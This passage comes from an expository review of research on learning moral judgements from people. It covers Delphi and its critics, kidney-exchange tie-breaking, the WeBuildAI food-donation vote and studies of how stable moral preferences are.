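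Age appears on both sides of the table, and participants' explanations suggest why it is so prominent. Of the reasons they gave for considering age, 64% were medical, such as life expectancy or the prospect of recovery, and only 7% were explicitly non-medical. When the second group could rate age and life expectancy separately, a longer life expectancy received an average of +1.30. Being older received +0.47, slightly in the older patient's favour, and only 21% thought it should count against them. Many people therefore seem to use age as a substitute for medical facts, as the model does in the ventilator example. The British Medical Association's guidance rejects age as a criterion on similar grounds, since a younger patient with other illnesses may be less likely to survive than an older one.

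The comparison is imperfect because the two surveys had different participants, and the first used age as an example in its instructions, which probably brought it to mind. Rating features one at a time also differs from choosing between two patients. Still, the researchers learned something they could not have learned from any number of comparisons between patients described only by age.

Their results also suggest that people asked to name relevant features can overlook some that they would consider important. Only 3% of the first group mentioned pregnancy, but 86% of the second thought it should count in a patient's favour, more than for almost any other feature. A prepared list avoids this problem, but somebody has to decide what goes on it.

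People also disagree about whether a feature should count for or against a patient. A low chance of survival counted against a patient for 51% of participants and in the patient's favour for 28%, perhaps because the second group saw such a patient as worse off. Low quality of life mattered to 59%, but its average rating was 0.03 because positive and negative ratings almost cancelled out. A designer who looked only at the averages would drop it as irrelevant. Some of the features that people want considered are also open to objection. A past violent crime received the lowest rating, −0.65, although it has no direct bearing on medical benefit.

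A designer who asks the public therefore has to combine conflicting answers about what the machine may take into account before combining conflicting answers about the cases. Chan and colleagues offer their data to policymakers who want to consider the community's values, but do not claim that moral conclusions follow directly from it.

### Deleting what should not count

Designers can also follow the German commission and delete forbidden features, but deletion does not always remove their influence. Suppose volunteers do favour the young as such, by 2.0, and the designers delete age before fitting the model but keep a record of who has retired. The data contain equal numbers of young and old patients, and 90% of the old and 5% of the young have retired. Then 5.3% of the retired patients are young, compared with 90.5% of the others. A linear model fitted without age will rate retired patients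 lower by (0.905 − 0.053) × 2.0, or about 1.7. The model therefore retains 85% of the forbidden preference as a penalty for being retired, which also applies to a young person who retired because of illness.

The designers could delete retirement too, but general health, frailty and life expectancy also correlate with age. Deleting all of them would leave little medically useful information. Chan and colleagues note that even a preference for patients with a longer life expectancy might penalise older people. A ban on distinguishing by age could therefore forbid either the use of age itself or any criterion that tends to leave older people worse off.

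A better method is to keep age in the data while fitting the model, and then enter the same age for every patient when the machine makes a decision. The fitted model places the preference for youth on age and gives retirement no weight, so setting the ages equal removes that preference from the decision. However, this works only if the data also include any factors for which age might be a proxy. In the earlier ventilator example, where nobody recorded life-years, both patients would get the same score. The machine would have no basis for choosing between them, although all the volunteers would want it to treat the older patient.

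If the designers invent the cases, they can make age and retirement vary independently, so neither can stand in for the other. They cannot do this with records of real patients.

### Delphi and moral judgement from free text

A more ambitious reply is to drop the list and let people describe situations in ordinary language. They can then mention whatever they consider relevant, and a large model might learn from examples which details change a judgement. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington built such a system, Delphi, and first described it in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021). The journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), reported further tests.

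They argue that designers who start from principles must use their own moral views to decide which principles to consider. Using a large collection of other people's judgements reduces this need without eliminating it. They trace the idea to the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 that a philosopher could present many moral cases to many people and look for common patterns in their judgements.

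Delphi takes a short text and returns a verdict such as "it's rude", along with a classification as good, bad or a matter of personal discretion. It can also agree or disagree with a moral statement. Its training data, the Commonsense Norm Bank, contain 1.7 million training examples based on four existing datasets, for which the original researchers had paid crowdworkers. About 1.5 million come from a single dataset of everyday social norms. Delphi's developers created many of the examples by reversing statements, turning them into questions and adding context to simple actions, so the total is not a count of separate human judgements. They trained an 11-billion-parameter language model on these examples, starting from one already trained on common-sense questions.

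Delphi is sensitive to small changes in context. It classifies killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. No designer had to define a feature that records why someone kills a bear. On new examples from the Norm Bank, Delphi's judgements matched those of crowdworkers 92.8% of the time, while GPT-4, given no examples, reached 79.5%. Jiang and colleagues wrote 259 situations that complicate a simple case by adding context. The added context always moved Delphi's judgement in the same direction as people's, and in 74.5% of cases by a similar amount.

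The 92.8% is less impressive than it looks. The test and training examples came from the same datasets, and training on only 0.1% of the data gave 86.9%, so most of the test cases must be fairly easy. The other language models were not trained on the Norm Bank and are now several generations old.

Delphi did worse once the public could use it. The Carnegie Council, an ethics institute, reports that visitors easily obtained racist, sexist and pro-genocidal judgements, and that a disclaimer was added to the website within days. Delphi's verdicts on money were also strange. It rated spending $15 on Christmas presents for one's own children as reasonable, $15,000 and $15 million as okay, and $15 billion as wasteful. According to Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas*, its researchers found that it struggled with possibly unlawful acts, such as running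 a red light when in a hurry.

Delphi's knowledge of other cultures is patchy. It correctly treats greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek as normal in France and rude in Vietnam, but it also treats eating with the left hand as normal in India, where many people find this offensive. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that most of the crowdworkers were educated white Americans.

### The critique by Talat and colleagues

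Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, argue that such systems are unsafe at any level of accuracy. Some of their objections are to using text in place of situations. Sentences are ambiguous. "Stabbing someone with a cheeseburger", for example, might mean that the cheeseburger is the weapon or that the victim is holding it. Short descriptions also leave out context that could change a judgement, and it may be impossible to know in advance which context a case requires. Talat and colleagues cite an experiment in which people made different choices when reading a moral dilemma than when acting it out in virtual reality.

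They also found that the data mix moral judgements with other kinds. Delphi's verdict on drinking soy milk with a soy allergy is "It's bad", but this is a health problem, not a moral failing. A model trained on such data cannot learn the difference.

Their main objection is that predicting moral judgements is not neutral. Jiang and colleagues present Delphi as a description of what people think, but Talat and colleagues reply that a system which answers a moral question tells someone what they ought to do, whatever its makers intended. An earlier version of the critique, *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), points out that the Delphi team's own plan for a machine ethics system ends with a stage called "Judge". Diverse answers are useful for describing a population, but a guide to action cannot both permit and forbid the same act.

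Talat and colleagues argue that averaging does not solve this problem either. The mean of many guesses at an ox's weight can be accurate because the ox has a true weight. Moral questions have no independent measurement to check an average against, and a majority may hold a prejudice, as many Europeans do against Roma. Moral views have improved through dissent, as they did on slavery, and people cannot argue with a statistical summary or hold it responsible.

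Jiang and colleagues concede some of this in their 2025 article, saying that they do not necessarily endorse the judgements in the Norm Bank and that Delphi is not ready to guide anyone's daily decisions. But they also used Delphi to choose the most morally positive sentences for a story-writing program, and other researchers have used it to steer software agents away from harmful actions in text-based games. In these uses, its predictions act as prescriptions. The objection is weaker against Delphi as a research instrument, because surveying moral opinion does not prescribe behaviour.

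### Why text hides the choice of features

Jiang and colleagues did not have to list features because other people had already chosen them for each sentence. Much of the source material comes from Reddit, especially a forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Each poster decided which facts to mention, and the dataset builders decided which posts to use and how to shorten them. The sentence about killing a bear to save a child gives an act and a purpose, but omits whether the bear was attacking and whether a loud noise would have driven it away.

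A machine that relied on such a model would also have to describe its situation in words. It could describe the ventilator decision as "treating a 70-year-old instead of a 40-year-old" or as "treating the patient who will live 15 more years instead of 5". Both descriptions can be true of the same two patients, but they are likely to lead to opposite judgements. Whoever programs the machine to write these descriptions chooses which features to include, without leaving a list that anyone else can inspect.

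A ban on considering a feature such as gender is also harder to enforce when the input is text. A designer can delete a column that records gender from a table, but a name, pronoun or job title in a sentence may still reveal it. The model has no single weight for gender that the designer could set to zero.

Auditors can still test for forbidden features by changing one phrase at a time. Jiang and colleagues tested Delphi on 38 statements about human rights, combined with 213 kinds of people, such as poor people or women, and treated every statement it disagreed with as a sign of bias. Delphi failed in 1.3% of cases overall and in about 6% of those that mentioned economic status. When they changed "have the right" to "should have the right", the overall figure fell to 0.2%. They took this as evidence that Delphi had learned people's aspirations as well as their prejudices. The drop also suggests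 that some of the original failures were not moral judgements, since "have the right" can be read as a claim about how the world treats poor people.

The team then collected corrected judgements on about 78,000 queries from the public website and retrained the model, which reduced the figure from 1.3% to 0.7%. This is an improvement, but such an audit covers only the differences the auditors thought to test. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* has the same limitation, because it covers nine factors and would not reveal a model's preference on any other.

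Jiang and colleagues put explicit features back in a further version of Delphi. It breaks a description into parts, infers unstated facts, such as likely harms, and checks them against ten moral rules from Gert, whose work Conitzer and colleagues had recommended as a source of features. It scored 3.7% better on morally extreme queries that had misled the original, such as genocide for a greater good, and 2.0% worse on ordinary examples. Users can at least trace a judgement back to the rules and inferred facts behind it, and dispute them.

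## Learning from small groups: kidneys and donated food

*Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020), the journal version of a 2018 paper, lists three reasons to leave a moral decision to a computer. There may be no time to ask a person, as in a car crash. Each decision may be too small to deserve a person's attention, although thousands of them together matter a great deal. Or the moral choice may be part of a calculation that people cannot do. Kidney exchange fits the third reason. Distributing donated food is closer to the second, because each choice is small and a charity makes dozens of them a day.

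In both settings the decision is real, narrow and repeated. A few features describe each option, so researchers can learn much more about a voter from a modest number of answers than from 14 crash dilemmas.

### How a kidney exchange matches people

Many patients who need a kidney know someone who is willing to give one but is medically incompatible with them. A kidney exchange lets such pairs trade. If the donor in each of two pairs is compatible with the patient in the other, both patients can receive a kidney. Trades can also form a cycle of three or four pairs. Longer cycles are rare because surgeons must operate on everyone at the same time, so that no donor can back out once their own patient has a kidney. Some exchanges also use chains, which begin with a donor who gives a kidney without asking for one in return.

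Software searches for the set of non-overlapping cycles and chains that gives a kidney to the most patients. Often several sets reach the same maximum. Suppose one pair has a patient with blood type A and a donor with type B, and two other pairs each have a patient with type B and a donor with type A. The first pair can trade with either of the others but not with both, since its donor can give only one kidney. Two patients receive a transplant either way, and one of the type B patients must wait. With the standard algorithm, incidental details of how the software works determine which one.

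In the US exchange, a committee sets weights that give some matches priority. The weights depend on factors such as which hospital registered the pair and whether the patient has donated an organ before. Freedman and colleagues considered this process opaque and ad hoc, and tried to learn the weights from people's judgements instead.

### Eight patients and 289 judges

They recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for money. In the first survey, 100 people each named four patient attributes that an allocation policy morally should consider and four that it should not. Age had 80 mentions in favour and 10 against. Health problems that people see as under the patient's control, such as those caused by drinking, had 53 in favour and 5 against, and other health problems unrelated to the kidneys had 44 and 9. Having dependents came fourth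 with only 18 in favour, so the researchers kept the top three. Their instructions had used age as an example, which probably raised its count. They also warned that people name only what occurs to them, a problem that the later ventilator surveys confirmed.

The researchers then gave each attribute two values, which made eight types of patient. In the second survey, 289 new participants each judged all 28 possible pairs of types, for a total of 8,092 comparisons. The average participant took seven minutes.

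Freedman and colleagues pooled all the answers and fitted a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each type of patient i a score pᵢ such that

P(i over j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

This is the logistic formula in another form, with each score equal to the exponential of the type's value. Only the ratios between scores matter, so the researchers set the highest score to 1.

| Age | Drinks before diagnosis | Other health problems | Comparisons won | Score |
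|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 a month | None | 94% | 1.000 |
| 30 | 1 a month | Skin cancer in remission | 77% | 0.236 |
| 30 | 5 a day | None | 63% | 0.103 |
| 70 | 1 a month | None | 56% | 0.070 |
| 30 | 5 a day | Skin cancer in remission | 44% | 0.036 |
| 70 | 1 a month | Skin cancer in remission | 36% | 0.024 |
| 70 | 5 a day | None | 24% | 0.011 |
| 70 | 5 a day | Skin cancer in remission | 6% | 0.003 |

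Heavy drinking lowered a patient's chances of being chosen more than cancer in remission did, but the comparisons do not show why. Some participants may have blamed the drinkers for their illness, while others may have expected a new kidney to do them less good. A policymaker might accept the medical reason and reject blame, but both produce the same score. The participants also had no expert advice on the outlook for someone with skin cancer in remission, which Freedman and colleagues thought a real process should provide.

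### A likely choice is not a large benefit

The model gives a probability of 1/1.103, or about 0.91, that a randomly chosen participant would prefer a healthy 30-year-old who rarely drinks to one who drinks heavily. The first patient's score is almost ten times the second's. A 0.9 chance of being preferred corresponds to a score ratio of 0.9/0.1, or 9.

Participants reported which patient they would choose, but not how strongly they preferred that patient, so the ratio measures only how reliably people choose one patient over the other. It does not show that the first patient's transplant has nine or ten times the social value. If two patients were identical except that one would live a month longer, 99 people in 100 might choose that one, and the ratio would be 99 although only a month is at stake. People might also divide evenly over a choice that all of them consider very important, and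 the ratio would be 1. Freedman and colleagues raise this objection themselves. They write that the highest score is more than four times the next, but that this does not make saving the first patient more than four times as important. They presume that ideal weights would rise with the scores, though not necessarily in proportion.

The mistake would be serious if the algorithm maximised the total score. Nine young, healthy heavy drinkers have a combined score of 0.93, so the algorithm would save one light drinker instead of all nine.

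Freedman and colleagues prevent this by running the search twice. The first search ignores the scores and finds the largest number of patients who can receive a kidney. The second maximises the total score, but only among solutions that help at least that many patients. The judgements of the 289 participants are therefore used only to break ties. The researchers thought it inappropriate to use them for anything more, because the survey had not asked anyone to weigh two patients of one type against three of another.

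Even in breaking ties, the size of the scores can matter in principle. Suppose one solution saves a patient of the highest-ranked type and one of the lowest, while another saves two patients of the second-highest type. With the fitted scores, the first solution scores higher, by 1.003 to 0.472. The researchers also tried weights that keep the same order but fall in equal steps from 1 to 0.993. With these, the second solution scores higher, by 1.998 to 1.993. In simulations, however, almost the same proportions of each type were matched under both sets of weights. Conflicts like this one must therefore have been rare or have balanced out, and nearly all the effect came from the order of the types.

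### Who gained and lost in the simulations

The researchers simulated five years of daily matching 20 times with each algorithm. Both matched about 61.7% of pairs overall. The standard algorithm matched every type of patient at about that rate, whereas the new one matched the highest-ranked type nearly twice as often as the lowest.

Almost all of this difference came from pairs that are hard to match, in which the patient has blood type O, the donor has type AB, or both. Type O patients can receive a kidney only from type O donors, and type AB donors can give only to type AB patients. Other pairs did about equally well under both algorithms. So a rule that sounds general, such as giving heavy drinkers lower priority, would mostly penalise those who already had few options. Freedman and colleagues did not say whether this finding counts for or against such a system.

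In *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, Freedman (2020) objected to using a single set of scores because a light drinker would then win every tie against an otherwise identical heavy drinker, even though some participants chose the heavy drinker. Her version uses the same survey data to estimate how the weights on age, drinking and cancer vary across the population. Each time a pair joins the exchange, the software draws one set of weights at random from this distribution and uses it to rank the possible recipients of that donor's kidney, so minority views decide some of the cases.

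In simulations, this method matched patients who placed higher on average in the sampled rankings, without reducing the number of transplants. But the test favours the method, because the software is designed to satisfy the same sampled rankings that the test uses to measure success. Because the weights are random, chance can also decide which of two patients receives a kidney. Some people may find this fairer than a fixed order, while others may find it arbitrary.

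### Food donations in Pittsburgh

412 Food Rescue, a non-profit in Pittsburgh, takes surplus food from grocery stores and other donors. Its dispatchers choose a recipient organisation, such as a food pantry or a shelter, and a volunteer drives the food there. On a busy day, each dispatcher has to place more than 100 donations. Dispatchers often choose whichever recipient is convenient, and 20% of the recipient organisations were getting 70% of the donations. The charity wanted an algorithm to reduce the dispatchers' workload and spread the food more fairly.

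Fairness has a cost here. Donors are often in wealthier areas, so the shortest drives tend to take food to people who need it less. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, let the people who run and use the service decide how to balance need against distance. They worked for a year with three employees, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers and six people from donor organisations. (One of the six volunteers was a couple who took part together.)

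The people who eat the donated food did not take part. Lee and colleagues explain that these clients generally know nothing about how the food reaches them, and that the charity did not have their contact details. Staff of the recipient organisations represented their interests. All but one of the participants were white, which the researchers attribute to the make-up of Pittsburgh's volunteers and non-profit staff and to having relied on people who came forward.

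The researchers took the features from their earlier interviews with stakeholders about fair allocation. For each possible recipient, the system records travel time, the number of clients, access to fresh food, household income, the poverty rate, the time since the last donation and the number of recent donations. It also records whether the food is of a common type. The researchers left out addresses and types of organisation because these might suggest clients' race, gender or age and so lead to prejudice.

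### Two models of the same person

Participants first compared 40 to 50 randomly generated pairs of recipients while thinking aloud, and the researchers fitted a linear Thurstone-Mosteller model to each person's answers. In a later session, participants wrote their own scoring rules by assigning points to each feature. Many then answered another 50 to 100 comparisons to retrain the first model. Finally, the 15 who had stayed with the study saw graphs of both models, without being told which was which, and reviewed every case where the models disagreed with each other or with the participant. Ten chose the learned model and five chose the rules they had written.

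The process changed some people's minds. One volunteer had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones, and decided while writing his rules that size should not matter. An employee gave more weight to poverty and income when she wrote rules, but more to travel time when she compared recipients, because the comparisons reminded her of daily operations. She kept the model learned from her comparisons. A man from a recipient organisation kept his own rules, although they predicted only 76% of his answers and the learned model predicted 90%. He thought policy should follow from principles rather than case-by-case reactions. The learned model's higher accuracy did not persuade him because he did not trust the answers it was predicting.

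*Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* (Kahng, Lee and colleagues, 2019) reports that the models were about 90% accurate on average. When tested on 50 new comparisons per person, the learned models of 14 participants predicted between 56% and 94% of the answers, with a mean of 83%. The lowest score was only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing between two options. The hand-written rules averaged 78%, but did better than the learned models for three people. Lee and colleagues noticed that accuracy was low for people who said they had applied their rules inconsistently.

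### A weighted vote with a human dispatcher

When a donation arrives, each person's model ranks all the eligible recipients, and a Borda count combines the rankings. The participants themselves decided how much each group's vote should count, and all but one wanted unequal weights. The system uses the average of their proposals and divides each group's share equally among its members:

| Group | Models | Share of the vote | Share per model |
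|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 3 | 46% | 15.3% |
| Recipient organisations | 8 | 24% | 3.0% |
| Volunteers | 6 | 19% | 3.2% |
| Donors | 6 | 11% | 1.8% |

An employee's model has more than eight times the influence of a donor's. Participants thought employees understood the whole operation best, while donors had no further part in it once the food left their premises. Even the donors gave themselves a low weight.

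Kahng and colleagues chose the Borda count because it tolerates prediction errors. If a model wrongly swaps two adjacent recipients in one person's ranking of several hundred, one recipient gains only one point and the other loses only one. The researchers assume that a predicted ranking differs from the true one at random, with larger differences less likely. If one recipient's average score under the true rankings is moderately higher than another's, the chance that prediction errors reverse their order shrinks exponentially as the number of voters grows. Rules based on majority comparisons, such as Copeland's, lack this protection because errors may flip a majority even when the true margin is clear.

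The proof does not cover errors that are all in the same direction. Several participants preferred medium-sized organisations to both small and large ones, which a linear model cannot represent. Lee and colleagues tried models that could, but these predicted slightly less well overall, probably because they had more weights to learn from the same few answers.

The vote produces a list of 12 recommended recipients, with each one's Borda score and average rank in each group, and a dispatcher makes the final choice from the list. Almost all the participants approved of this. A dispatcher may know things that the features don't include, such as that people at one organisation make peach pies.

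Participants also said that being consulted made the algorithm fairer and increased their trust in it, and eight came to see the charity more positively. One volunteer trusted the charity less after learning that its staff gave little weight to poverty, income and food access, the features she cared about most. Employees discovered that they disagreed about whether to favour medium-sized or large organisations. They had also assumed that volunteers cared mainly about short drives, but the models showed that many did not.

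These reactions are encouraging, but they come from volunteers whom the researchers paid and met repeatedly. One donor trusted the algorithm because he had come to know and trust the people who built it. A pantry that had no part in the project might be less willing to accept the algorithm's decision to send food elsewhere.

### What the food vote would have changed

Lee and colleagues ran the algorithm on 1,760 donations that the charity handled over five months in 2018 and compared the top recommendations with the dispatchers' actual choices.

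| | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Median donations per organisation | 2 | 4 |
| Most donations to one organisation | 59 | 20 |
| Gini index of donations (0 is equal, 100 is one organisation taking all) | 68 | 42 |
| Median poverty rate in recipients' areas | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median household income in recipients' areas | $42,255 | $40,275 |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

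The more even distribution is not strong evidence for learning people's values, because choosing recipients at random gave an even lower Gini index of 32. Most of the improvement could come from not relying on dispatchers' memories of where they had recently sent food. The shift towards poorer areas is better evidence, because random choice and human choice both roughly followed the mix of areas in which the organisations work. The models sent more food to areas with greater need, as their owners had asked, and also shortened the drives.

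The comparison of distances may make the algorithm look better than it is, because the simulation reproduced only some of the constraints that dispatchers face. It excluded recipients that were closed or did not take that type of food, but a dispatcher may also have sent food further because a closer pantry had turned it down.

### Who voted and how much the vote decided

| | Kidney exchange | Donated food |
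|---|---|---|
| Voters | 289 paid online workers | 23 models of people involved in the service |
| Knowledge | A short description of kidney waiting lists | Direct experience of the service |
| Comparisons per person | 28 | About 100 for many, 40 to 50 for some |
| Models | One for everyone | One per voter |
| Power of the vote | Breaks ties between solutions that help the most patients | Recommends 12 recipients to a dispatcher |
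| Chance to inspect or revise | None in the procedure | Graphs, retraining and a choice of models |

The food project gave its voters far more control than the kidney survey did, but it took four or five sessions per person, and eight of the 23 dropped out. No kidney exchange could run such sessions with everyone who might one day need a kidney. The kidney survey was cheap and quick, but it asked strangers to rank patients who had no say.

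Both designs limit the harm a bad model can do. In the kidney exchange, a flawed score can never reduce the number of transplants in a given round of matching. In the food system, a dispatcher can ignore a poor recommendation. However, a dispatcher with 100 donations to place may just accept the first name on the list, which gives the vote more influence than its designers intended.

People who vote on decisions that affect them have a reason to vote in their own interest. Lee and colleagues considered this unlikely to be a problem, because each person's model influences many decisions whose results that person cannot predict. Feffer and colleagues note that using the Borda count instead of averaging does not necessarily prevent strategic voting. A pantry employee knows how many clients her pantry serves and how poor its neighbourhood is. If she exaggerates the importance of those features,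 she will probably help her own pantry repeatedly, without having to predict any single decision.

People who answer comparisons are also limited to the options they are given. *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (2020), a critique of this way of collecting preferences, grants that it gives stakeholders some ways to provide input. But a participant who thinks that two pantries should share a donation, or that the charity should recruit more drivers, cannot say so by choosing between two recipients. People could raise such ideas in the food project's interviews, but the models could not use them.

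Neither study reports using its system to allocate real kidneys or food. Freedman and colleagues called theirs a proof of concept and advised against using its weights directly. They wrote that a real exchange would need finer categories than two ages, expert medical advice, and the involvement of patients, donors and surgeons. Lee and colleagues built their tool into the charity's record system, but participants tried it on a researcher's laptop, and a field trial was still the next step when they published. The evidence on outcomes therefore comes from simulations, which cannot show whether dispatchers would follow the recommendations or whether the people who lost out would accept them.

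## From recorded choices to values

One participant in the food project preferred his own written rules to a model that predicted his answers better, because he doubted his answers. His problem is part of value specification, the task of telling a machine, in a form it can use, what it should aim at or respect. A designer who learns values from people hopes to do this without writing down any principles. But the machine receives only the choices each person made at a particular moment, between options a researcher wrote.

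Suppose a volunteer, choosing on a screen who should get a kidney, picks a 30-year-old over a 60-year-old. Her click is a choice. If she would make it again next week, with the two descriptions swapped left to right, she has a stable preference. If she would still make it after thinking about her reasons and learning the relevant facts, it is a considered judgement. Her values are the things she cares about that explain the judgement, such as long lives or giving everyone a fair share of life. A stable preference may not be a considered judgement, because it may be a prejudice that she would reject on reflection. Two people with different values can also agree about one case and then disagree about the next.

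### Asking the same question again

Researchers who collect moral judgements usually ask each question once, so they cannot tell a stable preference from a passing one. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) repeated questions in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In each session, participants made 60 choices between two fictional kidney patients, and six of the pairs appeared in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the patients and their features to make repeated pairs harder to recognise. They ran two studies and analysed only participants who had answered at least 300 questions, which left 19 of 30 recruits in the first and 52 of 82 in the second.

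The researchers measured stability as the share of a person's answers to a repeated question that match that person's more frequent answer. It can range from 50% to 100%. In the second study, where each repeated pair appeared twice per session, stability averaged above 99% for three easy pairs, such as one in which the first patient was better off on nearly every feature. For three harder pairs, which divided the participants, it was 85.8%, 86.4% and 87.9%, so people departed from their usual answer 12% to 14% of the time. Only five of the 52 participants gave the same answer every time on all six pairs. In the first study, which used fewer features, people departed from their usual answer on the three harder pairs 5% to 10% of the time.

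Carelessness does not seem to be the main reason people changed their answers. On the three divisive pairs, people took longer over their unusual answers than over their usual ones. Their answers were also less stable when a model fitted to all their answers gave the two patients similar scores, which suggests that many of the changes came on close calls.

Stability limits how accurate a model can be. A model that always returns the same prediction for the same case does best by predicting the person's usual answer, so on the three divisive pairs no such model could match more than about 86% to 88% of the answers. The true limit is probably a little lower, because someone who answered 20 times by tossing a coin would appear about 59% stable rather than 50%. If a test were split evenly between cases like the easy pairs and cases like the divisive ones, even a perfect model would score only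 about 93%. Boerstler and colleagues' models, fitted to each person, averaged around 90%, so a better algorithm may improve accuracy only a little.

A survey that asks each question once also can't show which answers are unusual for the person who gave them. The averages and spreads in the second study imply that if someone answered the same divisive question twice, the two answers would differ 17% to 20% of the time, assuming they are independent.

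Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and checked how often pairs of models agreed across all possible pairs of patients. For comparison, they simulated people who followed one fixed rule without error. These are the results with random forests, which combine many decision trees:

| Models compared | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Same person, different sessions | 80.9% | 79.6% |
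| Different people | 75.2% | 73.4% |
| Simulated person with a fixed rule, different sessions | 88.3% | 88.6% |

The third row shows that 60 answers are too few to model even a perfectly consistent person accurately, so more than half of the disagreement in the first row could come from having too little data. The remaining gap of seven to nine percentage points suggests that people did decide differently from one session to the next. People agreed with their own models from other days only about six points more than with other people's models. However, the models for different people used more data, from all their sessions, so this comparison probably understates how much people differ.

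The researchers think a single survey session is adequate when the answers are likely to be clear, or when 80% to 90% stability is enough, but not for deciding who gets a kidney.

### A change of mind or noise

A designer can average out random changes in people's answers by asking more questions, but if people change their minds, the average may represent a view that they never held. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) tried to separate random changes from changes of mind in *Moral Change or Noise?*, using a larger sample and patients described by eight features. They analysed 404 people who had given valid answers in at least three of five sessions. On average, people departed from their usual answer to a repeated question 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the question involved more trade-offs.

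The researchers then divided the participants by whether their answers were stable and whether the models fitted to their separate sessions were. On both measures, 147 people were stable and 153 were unstable. Neural networks trained on each person's answers made wrong predictions 16 percentage points more often for the people who were unstable on both. For a language model trained on everybody's answers together, the gap was 5 points, but that model was less accurate for all groups.

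Some of this gap is unavoidable, since people who answer the same question in different ways are harder to predict. The change in the models' error rate over time is a better sign of real change. For the group that was unstable on both measures, the error rate rose with the number of questions since training in three of the four sessions tested as starting points. Random mistakes alone would keep the error rate high without making it rise.

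Even the more stable participants came to base their choices on fewer features over the sessions. Keswani and colleagues offer two explanations. People may have become tired and started to ignore information, in which case a designer should trust their early answers. Or they may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case the later answers are better. The recorded choices look the same either way, so a designer would have to ask people why they chose as they did to tell which explanation is right.

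### What a weighted sum leaves out

Even someone who never changes their answers may decide in a way the model cannot represent. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the American public about who should receive a kidney. Each participant imagined sitting on a hospital committee, discussed which features should count, and then talked through three choices between patients.

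Ten of the 20 people interviewed used thresholds or treated a feature non-linearly in some other way. One said that a child's suffering at losing a parent was enormous whether there were one or two children, so she counted only whether a patient had any dependents. Others ignored waiting time until it approached five years, because the interviewer had told them that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average. Some also made exceptions. Two people thought that dependents mattered only if either they or the patient were young, and another would normally favour whoever had waited longest but said that a newcomer with one year to live "has to trump" someone in less need.

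A linear model cannot capture even the simplest of these rules. Suppose someone gives a patient one point for having any children and 0.1 points for each year of life gained. She prefers a patient with one child and 10 years to gain, who gets 2.0 points, to a patient with no children and 15 years, who gets 1.5. She also prefers a patient with one child and 15 years, who gets 2.5 points, to a patient with three children and 10 years, who gets 2.0. A linear model that adds w for each child and v for each year must satisfy two conditions to reproduce these choices:

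- w > 5v, for the first choice
- 2w < 5v, for the second choice

If extra years count in a patient's favour, v is positive and no value of w satisfies both. More answers from her would not help, because the problem is the form of the model.

Designers can fix this by adding a feature that records whether a patient has any children. As *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* points out, a linear model is linear only in the features it uses, so richer features can let it represent non-linear values. But the designers have to know which thresholds to include, and these differ between people.

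In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) have the model learn the thresholds itself. It first learns how each person converts a feature into points, allowing one feature to change how another counts, and then compares the patients' totals. They tested it on participants from both of Boerstler and colleagues' studies. It correctly predicted 90% of choices in each study, compared with 90% and 89% for ordinary logistic regression, which is linear.

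The gain in accuracy was negligible, but the new model described some people's decisions differently. In its description of one participant, the first dependent mattered far more than the second, and years of life gained mattered only for patients with no dependents. Logistic regression captured neither pattern, yet it was almost as accurate for this person (76% against 78%) because these details do not affect the choice between most pairs of patients. A kidney programme that chose its model by accuracy alone would have little reason to prefer either, although the two would give the kidney to different patients in some cases. But such a small difference in accuracy is only weak evidence that the participant follows the new model's rules. The researchers could confirm that the model recovers the correct rules only for simulated decision-makers, whose rules they had written themselves.

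A model's handling of uncertainty is harder to fix than its handling of thresholds. Six of the 20 interviewees lacked confidence in some of their decisions, and several wanted more information about the patients before deciding. In one of the three choices, patient A would gain 10 years and had a dependent, while patient B would gain 20 years and had none. One participant called the decision really difficult but chose patient B. Another thought the advantages cancelled out and chose whoever had waited longer. A logistic model gives each patient a probability of about 0.5 of being chosen when their scores are close. It therefore cannot distinguish a person who is torn between two strong reasons from one who doesn't care, or from one who would decide easily if she knew the patients' ages.

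Four interviewees changed their minds during the conversation. One had said that a patient's ability to work should not matter, but reconsidered when he noticed that it might indicate the patient's quality of life after the transplant. Keswani and colleagues could see from the interview that he had found a new reason, whereas a survey would have recorded his change of mind as an inconsistency.

### Asking more informative questions

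If answers are scarce, a designer can try to choose more informative questions. In active learning, an algorithm uses a person's answers so far to select the next comparison, usually one whose answer is hard to predict with the current model, since an easily predicted answer would add little information.

*On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) argues that active learning relies on stable preferences, limited noise and a suitable type of model. The study simulated people who violate these assumptions and compared two active learning methods with random questions. When the simulated people's preferences changed drastically partway through and there were many features, both methods did no better than random questions, or did worse. With few features, one of the methods recovered quickly. Active learning also lost its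 advantage when the model's form was very different from the person's real decision process, such as when a linear model was fitted to the answers of someone who follows a decision tree. But if the person's answers varied only on close calls, the better of the two methods still beat random questions.

These are simulations, so they show when the method could fail, not how often it does. But Boerstler and colleagues' results give a reason for concern, because people contradict themselves most on comparisons near the point where they switch from one patient to the other, and those comparisons are the most informative.

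### When the format leaves out an answer

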